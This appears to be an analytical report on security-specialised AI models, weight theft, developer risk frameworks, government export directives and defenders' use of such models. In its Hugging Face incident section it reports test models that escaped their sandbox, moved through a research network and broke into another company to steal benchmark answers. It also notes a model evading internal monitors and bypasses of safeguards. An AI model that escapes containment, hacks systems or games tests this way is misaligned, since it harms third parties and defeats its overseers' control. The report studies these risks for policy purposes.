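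An imitator who wants only one skill may need far less data. A few thousand good examples can noticeably improve a model that already programs well, and a busy security team might produce that many through legitimate use of the specialist. A dishonest employee could copy them from the team's files without sending the specialist any unusual requests. The developer's monitoring would not detect this, so the developer would have to rely on the customer to notice the theft.

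## How developers' risk frameworks and governments treat security-tuned models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A developer that makes a permissive variant of a model can assess it as a new model, give it the original model's rating, or leave it unrated and only restrict who may use it. The choice matters for theft because a high rating can oblige the developer to guard the weights better, while restrictions on customers don't stop a thief from using the model.

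### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defined in April 2025 as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High could make existing ways of causing such harm easier. A model rated Critical could create new ones. In cybersecurity, either of the abilities listed for a rating is enough to earn it:

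| Rating | What the model can do | When OpenAI needs safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| High | Carry out whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or find and exploit useful vulnerabilities automatically, so that attackers can operate on a larger scale | Before release |
| Critical | Develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal | During development and before release |

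OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first model at that level, and released it two days later. OpenAI based the rating on Astra's ability to find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The framework gives no number for "many". The successes OpenAI described in detail involved only a browser, a JavaScript engine and an operating system. But OpenAI was probably right not to wait for more examples, because it would have kept training and using Astra under weaker protection in the meantime.

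According to OpenAI's system card, the framework requires safeguards for a model rated Critical even when only the company's own staff use it, so they applied to Astra before it had any customers. OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and monitored every internal session in which the model used tools. The monitoring system alerted people who could stop the work. Astra models had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and their use was then restricted for a period before they became more widely available inside the company as coding agents.

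OpenAI began these changes in August, when it thought Astra might be Critical but had not finished testing it. OpenAI compared this with June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology. Acting early makes particular sense for theft, since an intruder can copy a model just as easily before testing is finished.

To release Astra, OpenAI had to guard against malicious users and against harmful, unauthorised actions by the model itself. It trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is stricter with accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. Another system monitors the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can stop it.

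OpenAI is relying more on that last safeguard, monitoring, while its models are becoming harder to monitor. The system card reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than Sol does, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to try.

### How OpenAI rates its specialists

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly cross a threshold that the company's existing safeguards don't cover, so a fine-tuned version doesn't automatically qualify. If OpenAI trained a variant only to refuse less, it could argue that its assessment of the original model still applied.

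OpenAI has given its recent security-tuned models their own ratings. The Next Web noted that OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August with its system card still to come. Approved customers could therefore use the model before outsiders could read the tests behind its rating. OpenAI did better with GPT-6 Cyber, which had a system card at launch.

OpenAI also tests its biology specialist separately. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers biological and chemical risk, with tests of virology troubleshooting and protein function, and has separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Covering cybersecurity is good practice because a biology model keeps most of the hacking skill of the general model it came from.

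Both security specialists got the same ratings as their parent models, High for GPT-5.6-Cyber and Critical for GPT-6 Cyber. This is unsurprising because the thresholds measure capability, and training a model to refuse less does not necessarily make it more capable. As a result, the ratings don't reflect how often a model refuses, which matters a great deal if customers may be dishonest. Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both rated High, although GPT-5.6-Cyber answers nearly all of the sensitive requests that Sol refuses.

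OpenAI deals with this difference by limiting who can use a model. When it released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026, it wrote that it expected its existing kinds of safeguards to be enough for the more powerful general models it would release next, but that models "made more permissive for cybersecurity work require more restrictive deployments". So a model's ability determines its rating, and its permissiveness also affects who can use it.

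This led OpenAI to release a security specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, in August while it was still holding back Astra, a general model. Axios reports that this was because GPT-5.6-Cyber, unlike Astra, reached only the High threshold.

The framework alone would also let OpenAI protect GPT-5.6-Cyber's weights no better than Sol's, even though a thief could start using GPT-5.6-Cyber sooner. OpenAI's stricter internal rules from August partly correct this, because they cover its specialist security models as well as Astra.

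OpenAI's risk framework doesn't limit how many customers a model can have, even if the model is rated Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI plans to extend GPT-6 Cyber from a select group to everyone in Daybreak Red, its tier for offensive testing. The framework requires only that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether the evidence is good enough.

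### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's cyber ratings. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI models and the automation of AI research, but not for cyberattacks. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, it said the policy had not required the restriction.

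Under version 3, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports on its models. If a new model is "significantly more capable" than those in the latest report, the company must also explain how it changes the risk analysis. Removing a classifier does not make a model more capable, so a permissive variant made this way needs no new analysis. Claude Mythos 5 is the clearest example because it differs from Claude Fable 5 only in its terms of access and its looser safeguards.

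One advantage of this approach is that Anthropic can't neglect the security of the public version's weights on the grounds that they are less dangerous. The disadvantage is that Anthropic has not committed in advance to tightening security when a model reaches a particular level of hacking ability, so outsiders have to trust it to decide correctly each time.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a cyber threshold. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reaches it by providing "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google assesses a new frontier model for its first release, and later versions if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

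A variant with new training in reverse engineering, like GPT-5.4-Cyber, would probably need a new assessment under this rule. A variant that only refuses less might not, because its capabilities would be the same. Google could reasonably argue that it should have tested the original model with its refusals disabled, so the first assessment would already cover the variant. This holds only if those tests brought out everything the model could do.

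Google recommends security at about SL2 on RAND's scale for a model that reaches its cyber threshold. That level is too weak to stop criminal syndicates or disgruntled employees, and it seems low for a model that could, by Google's definition, contribute to severe harm.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government has gone further than any of these frameworks. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national's access to the models. The order took effect immediately, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered Anthropic's foreign employees because US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of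 export controls of this kind.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards, a concern that began with the Amazon researchers' report. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for much of the alarm. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes him as saying that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Washington in April that the company "had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks acknowledged there was "some truth to it".

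Anthropic obeyed the order but objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards, and none had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic also thought that no developer could make a model impossible to trick, and argued that if the government recalled every model with a narrow weakness, developers would essentially have to stop releasing new ones.

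Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order.

Anthropic had the stronger argument about the bypass, since much weaker models could do the same work. But the bypass does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately left the cybersecurity safeguards off that model and there was little to bypass. The government may have restricted it because it was the same underlying model. Officials may also have worried about who was using it, as an unnamed source suggested in linking the controls to a suspected China-linked intrusion. The government has not published enough evidence for outsiders to know the reason.

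The order in which officials lifted the restrictions suggests that they cared a lot about who the users were. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers got it back first. Fable 5, which had more safeguards, stayed offline until 1 July. This order makes more sense if the danger comes mainly from unknown users than from weak safeguards, because Anthropic knew its Mythos customers by name, while Fable was open to the public.

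When Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, he referred to an evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion usually means that technology reaches someone other than the approved recipient. DW reports that the conditions included Anthropic's promise to detect and address security risks proactively.

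Anthropic also trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming more often than before. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, they thought highly of the safeguards that had worried other officials enough to shut the models down.

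To avoid another such dispute, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores four things:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond tools that are already available
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique

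The Amazon bypass would score low on the first of these. A scale like this would have given both sides something more definite to argue about in June, though companies that sell or host AI models have an interest in low scores. It would be less useful for specialist models, because when a developer has removed a safeguard on purpose, how severe a bypass is matters less than whether the customer can be trusted.

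Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials can test both the models and their safeguards before broad release. The company said it would tell the government about significant bypasses and set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

### Government approval of customers

OpenAI faced similar restrictions with GPT-5.6, a general model rather than a security specialist. On 26 June, it limited the release to a small group at the administration's request. AsiaOne reports that the administration approved the roughly 20 customers who had access. OpenAI puts it more mildly, describing trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials saw the list but did not choose who was on it.

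The difference determines who is responsible if an honest company is left out or a dishonest one gets in. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said it should not become "the long-term default".

The request came less than a month after a presidential order of 2 June, which set out a plan for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described these reviews as voluntary, and officials had not yet worked out the details. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model, without a law or any oversight.

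The limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the administration was worried about more than one company, although Anthropic had reason to suspect that it was being singled out. The Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March after a dispute over military use of its models. OpenAI soon moved beyond the limits on GPT-5.6, and by 9 July it was describing safeguards built to deliver the models "at scale, around the world".

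The government has kept a narrower role in Anthropic's verified access program, where it helps review applications for Specialized Access, the highest tier. Officials may know things that a company can't find out, such as whether an applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service. They also know more about which power stations and water systems an attack could endanger.

However, the government is not a neutral judge, because its intelligence agencies use unrepaired flaws to spy on other countries and could prefer that some researchers not find and fix them. A foreign company that competes with an American one may also doubt that it will get a fair hearing. Anthropic has said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The same standard would make sense for approving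 customers.

### Whether the law treats a fine-tune as a new model

Three laws on frontier AI apply to these developers or soon will. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission has published guidelines on how it interprets those rules.

| Law | How it treats a security fine-tune | When the developer must report stolen weights |
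|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | As a modification, with a new public report if the change is substantial | If the theft leads to death or bodily injury, within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California, but within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | As the same model if the original developer made it; as a new model if another company made it with enough computing power | After a serious incident, without undue delay; within five days of learning of the theft for companies that follow the EU's code of practice |

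Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. California does not define how much change is substantial, but it requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they decide. OpenAI could treat GPT-6 Cyber as substantially modified because of its extra training, while Anthropic could reasonably conclude that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 need only one report.

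The reporting duty applies even when a developer has few customers, because making a model available to any outside party for use counts as deployment. Giving GPT-6 Cyber to a select group therefore counted. Access given mainly for developing or testing the model is exempt, so a helpful-only version that OpenAI gives to biological risk testers would probably need no public report, even though a thief might prefer it to any model the company sells.

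The EU's approach depends more on who did the training. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a developer does to a model after its first large training run counts as part of that model's lifecycle, so GPT-6 Cyber would be another version of Astra. OpenAI could still have more work to do, because the code of practice requires a developer to update its safety report if a change seriously undermines its earlier reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Training a model to stop refusing attack requests could well do that.

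A different company that fine-tunes the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train an open-weight model, a security firm building a specialist on it would have to use more than 10²⁵ to cross that threshold. Security fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that, so most such specialists would not count as new models, even if they refused far fewer requests to carry out attacks. The rule is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of danger because a small amount of training can remove most of a model's refusals.

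The rules on theft have a larger gap. California requires developers to report the theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. Someone could steal GPT-6 Cyber and use it to empty bank accounts for months, and OpenAI might have no duty under this part of the law to tell the state. Other parts require reports of some catastrophic harm, but a report made after the harm would come too late to be much use.

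The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 contained a stronger rule. It would have required a report whenever the theft of weights gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. The state later rewrote the act to follow California's much more closely. The earlier version suited security models better, because a report of a theft is most useful before the thief has attacked anyone.

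Among these rules, only the EU's code of practice calls for developers to report the theft itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. A developer that follows the code sends the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious breach, including the theft of weights. That is quick by legal standards, but a thief could start using a permissive variant on the first day. The AI Office would still have to decide whether to warn the hospitals, banks and software maintainers that the thief might attack.

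## What a stolen specialist adds when open models are close behind

Uplift depends on what else an attacker could use, so a criminal who steals GPT-6 Cyber gains little if a free model would have done the same job. For most attackers in late 2026, the best alternative is an open-weight model, and Saebo and colleagues found that these models almost never refuse security requests.

### Why a small advantage can matter a lot

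Suppose a gang's free model gets each step of a break-in right 90% of the time, and a stolen specialist would do so 97% of the time. If one mistake ends the attack and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing an n-step attack is 0.90^n with the free model and 0.97^n with the stolen one.

| Steps in the attack | Free model | Stolen specialist | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 97% | 7 points |
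| 5 | 59% | 86% | 27 points |
| 20 | 12% | 54% | 42 points |
| 100 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 5 points |

The gang might need only one step to break into a clinic that never changed an old password. The specialist is very capable against such a clinic but adds little, because the free model usually succeeds too. If the attack takes 20 steps, the same small advantage on each step makes the gang more than four times as likely to succeed with the specialist as with the free model. If it takes 100 steps, both models nearly always fail.

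The table assumes the gang gets only one try. If nobody notices the failures and the gang can try the 20-step attack ten times, the free model has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, and the specialist's uplift falls to 27 points. Catching failed attacks makes a company safer from both models, but it also gives attackers more reason to want the specialist.

Tests of real models show a similar pattern. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. But GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench to Mythos 5's 78.0%, and in a six-hour test on ExploitGym it completed 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247. Z.ai published these figures to promote its model,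 but they show it well behind on two of the three tests. On this evidence, a thief who already had GLM-5.3 would gain almost nothing from Mythos 5 for finding flaws, but might get nearly twice as many working exploits.

### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. *Open-weight models* explains that Epoch AI took the score of GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index (the Cyber ECI), and checked when the best closed models had been at the same level.

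The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own tests of earlier models. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out. Both findings can be true because models can improve a great deal in half a year.

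Open models may lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general ability, where Epoch AI put the average lag at four months between January and May. But a single number for cybersecurity would obscure differences between tasks. If the eWeek figures are right, open models caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws within about two months of its launch, but were still well behind at exploiting them.

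### How quickly a stolen model loses its lead

A stolen copy stays as it was on the day of the theft, while open models improve. If open models take L months to match a specialist after its release, and the theft happens t months after release, the thief's lead over open models lasts about L − t months. With a lag of six to seven months, a copy stolen on release day keeps its lead for that long, and a copy stolen five months later keeps it for only one or two. The thief also loses some of this time setting up hardware and, if the model still refuses requests, retraining it.

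Slow patching complicates this conclusion, because attackers can use old flaws for as long as people run old software. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in its source code but not yet shipped them to users. In a similar test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches. With their safeguards off, Anthropic's public models could also do this, though less often.

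A stolen specialist could therefore stay dangerous for years, but once an open model can exploit the same unpatched machines, attackers no longer need the specialist to attack them. Slow patching increases the harm that attackers can do with any model. It increases the uplift from a stolen specialist only where the specialist can still find or exploit something that open models can't.

Each new model gives thieves something else to steal, so guarding one release for seven months isn't enough. Estimates of how far open models lag are based on released models, so they can understate the lead of a thief who takes a model before its release. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an unreleased model that had spent months finding critical flaws in major browsers and operating systems.

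In biology, where defences take far longer to build, the first months matter less.

### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI internally tested several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym. It had reduced the models' refusals and left off the classifiers to measure the most they could do. OpenAI (2026) says the test environment had no direct internet access, and the models could install software only through an internal program that fetched it. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, escaped from the test environment and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access.

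The models then inferred that Hugging Face might host the test's answers. They broke into its systems and took the answers from a production database. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI concluded that the models were fixated on solving the test.

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the activity to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the test didn't need to stop. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* dates the break-in at Hugging Face to the weekend of 11 July. The agents also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

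Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. Staff had to reconstruct what happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

Hugging Face first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the credentials in the log from leaving the company.

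Hugging Face did not yet know whose models were attacking it. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believed his team had caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. It deactivated and encrypted the prototype, and let Hugging Face into its trusted access program.

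In this case the restrictions hindered the defenders while denying attackers very little, because log analysis is among the defensive tasks least useful to an attacker and a free model did it anyway. Hugging Face could work around the restrictions because it had the hardware and staff to run a large model. A hospital in the same position might have had to read the log by hand or wait for outside specialists.

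Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. It added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Verified access could also have solved the problem, but only if approval had come before the intrusion, since a review that takes two days is little help to a company with an intruder already in its network.

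The incident is also some of the best evidence for guarding permissive models closely. The models in the test had few refusals and no classifiers, much like a stolen permissive variant, and they broke into a technology company without human direction. OpenAI later tested this and said the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. The incident doesn't measure uplift, because nobody gave an open-weight model the same task. OpenAI's models also needed a lot of computing power to escape, and a thief would have to pay for that computing power.

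### What defenders did with their head start

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. For this to work, fixes have to reach users before open models catch up. If the lag is six to seven months, open models should have reached Mythos Preview's level in October or November.

The partners found flaws quickly. Mozilla credited Mythos Preview with 271 of the security bugs it fixed for Firefox 150, and rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In April it fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources. Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered* that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively".

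Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits this as much to better techniques for steering the models and filtering out their false alarms as to the model itself. Mozilla also has engineers whose job is to fix Firefox, and many software projects have no such staff.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across Project Glasswing between April and July, plus 5,500 that Anthropic verified by October through its own scans of open-source software. People had rated more than 33,000 of them as high or critical severity. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

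Repairs are harder to count, and the visible numbers are poor. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives these totals for early November:

| Anthropic's open-source ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
| Made public | 7,349 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
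| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger since September, but only 15 fixes. The ledger covers only part of the program, so the low number of fixes may not mean the program is failing. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger omits repairs that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly make to their own software. Most entries are probably also unconfirmed, since Anthropic had verified only about 5,500 open-source flaws by October. The ledger is good evidence that volunteers are falling behind but weak evidence about large companies.

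VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the findings were unimpressive. But attackers exploit few flaws in general (only about 1% of those catalogued in 2025 had been exploited by the end of that year), and the number would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

### Why repair is slower than discovery

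A paper from May 2026 explains why finding more flaws doesn't automatically make software safer. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of each accepted fix into stages:

cost per accepted fix = (G + V + R + T) / (N × π)

The costs are G for generating reports with a model, V for checking whether they are right, R for preparing patches and tests, and T for the maintainers' own review and release work. N is the number of reports, and π is the fraction that describe real vulnerabilities. AI has greatly reduced G, but the other costs still depend mostly on people's time.

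If each report takes h hours to check and an hour costs w, checking N reports costs V = N × h × w. If a share π of the reports describe real flaws, the checking cost per real flaw is h × w / π. This cost doesn't depend on the price of the model or the number of reports, so cheaper searching doesn't reduce it.

Pesoli and colleagues apply the model to Anthropic's earlier work on Firefox, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports and Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. So π was 19.6%, or about one real flaw for every five reports. If an expert costs $100 to $250 an hour and needs half an hour to two hours per report, checking costs $255 to $2,545 for each real flaw. The researchers guess that running Claude cost $227 to $909 per real flaw. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Mozilla's accounts, but they show that checking can easily cost more than searching.

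Better models can help by raising π. Anthropic now claims that 94.2% of its findings are true positives, which would cut the checking cost to between about $53 and $531. VulnCheck doubts that this rate properly accounts for duplicates and withdrawn reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Even if every report were correct, people would still have to review each patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release it, and in open-source projects many of them do this unpaid in the evenings.

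Anthropic agreed in June that this is the bottleneck. In October it admitted that Glasswing had not "achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk", although finding flaws was easier than ever (Anthropic, 2026). This admission deserves weight because a developer has little reason to understate the success of its own program.

Anthropic has responded by offering open-source projects free scans that include a proof of concept and suggested patches. *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that projects get these results sooner, but that the results may contain mistakes. Some maintainers had asked for everything the model found, even if it was unreviewed. VulnCheck objects that the service shifts the work of checking the findings onto maintainers. Both can be right, since a well-staffed project may want raw findings that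 a lone volunteer wouldn't have time to check.

In the long run, Anthropic wants to automate most sorting and patching. That is the right work to automate, but The Hacker News notes that AI-written patches can introduce new security risks. Someone also has to install the patches. In September, the programmer jyn argued in *a year to fix security* that the release of GLM-5.3-flash, a cheap open model, meant that Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak were running out of time, and that the remaining hard part was deploying the fixes.

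### Restriction, wide access and staged access

Supporters of restriction can point to Firefox, a widely used browser in which a few months of exclusive access led to hundreds of repairs. Later open models can't exploit the repaired flaws on updated machines. A mistaken restriction is also easier to correct than a mistaken release.

The best reply is that the restriction no longer keeps the ability from attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In Uren's reading, the agencies think powerful offensive AI can no longer be kept in friendly hands. This is persuasive for finding flaws, where open models have caught up, but premature for writing exploits, where a restricted model still has a large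 lead. However, a restriction is worth much less if defenders use the extra months to find flaws that nobody repairs.

Delangue argues for wide access. He told Forlini that attackers ignore guardrails and that open-source models are the fastest way to give every defender the same capabilities. The presidential adviser David Sacks added that there was no reason to stop American models from doing what Chinese models already do. Delangue's company depends on open models, but the events of July support both men on work like log analysis. Refusing a task mainly drives honest customers away if a free model does it well.

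Their argument is weaker for abilities that open models don't yet have. Attackers can use a new exploit-writing model on the day it appears, while defenders have to check its findings, write patches and persuade people to install them. Wide access would give defenders more findings when they already struggle to handle the ones they have. An open release also removes any chance to correct a mistake. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive security or sensitive biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI. Nobody can now add safeguards to the copies people have downloaded.

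Staged access is meant to provide some of both benefits. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security abilities to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue later. Even Z.ai initially let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

The main objection to staged access is that it favours well-connected defenders. Hugging Face, a prominent AI company, got into OpenAI's program only after OpenAI's models had attacked it, and a small hospital would probably wait longer. OpenAI also concedes that its extra safety checks can block legitimate defensive work. Developers could address much of this objection by approving incident responders in advance and restricting staged access to exploit writing, with tasks that give attackers little help open to everyone from the start.

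They would still have to decide how long each stage should last. A fixed period of a few months suits Firefox, which most people update automatically, better than a water plant's control system, which may have to wait a year for a shutdown before it can be updated. Widening access once enough affected machines have the fixes would make more sense, but for much open-source software, nobody knows how many machines run it.
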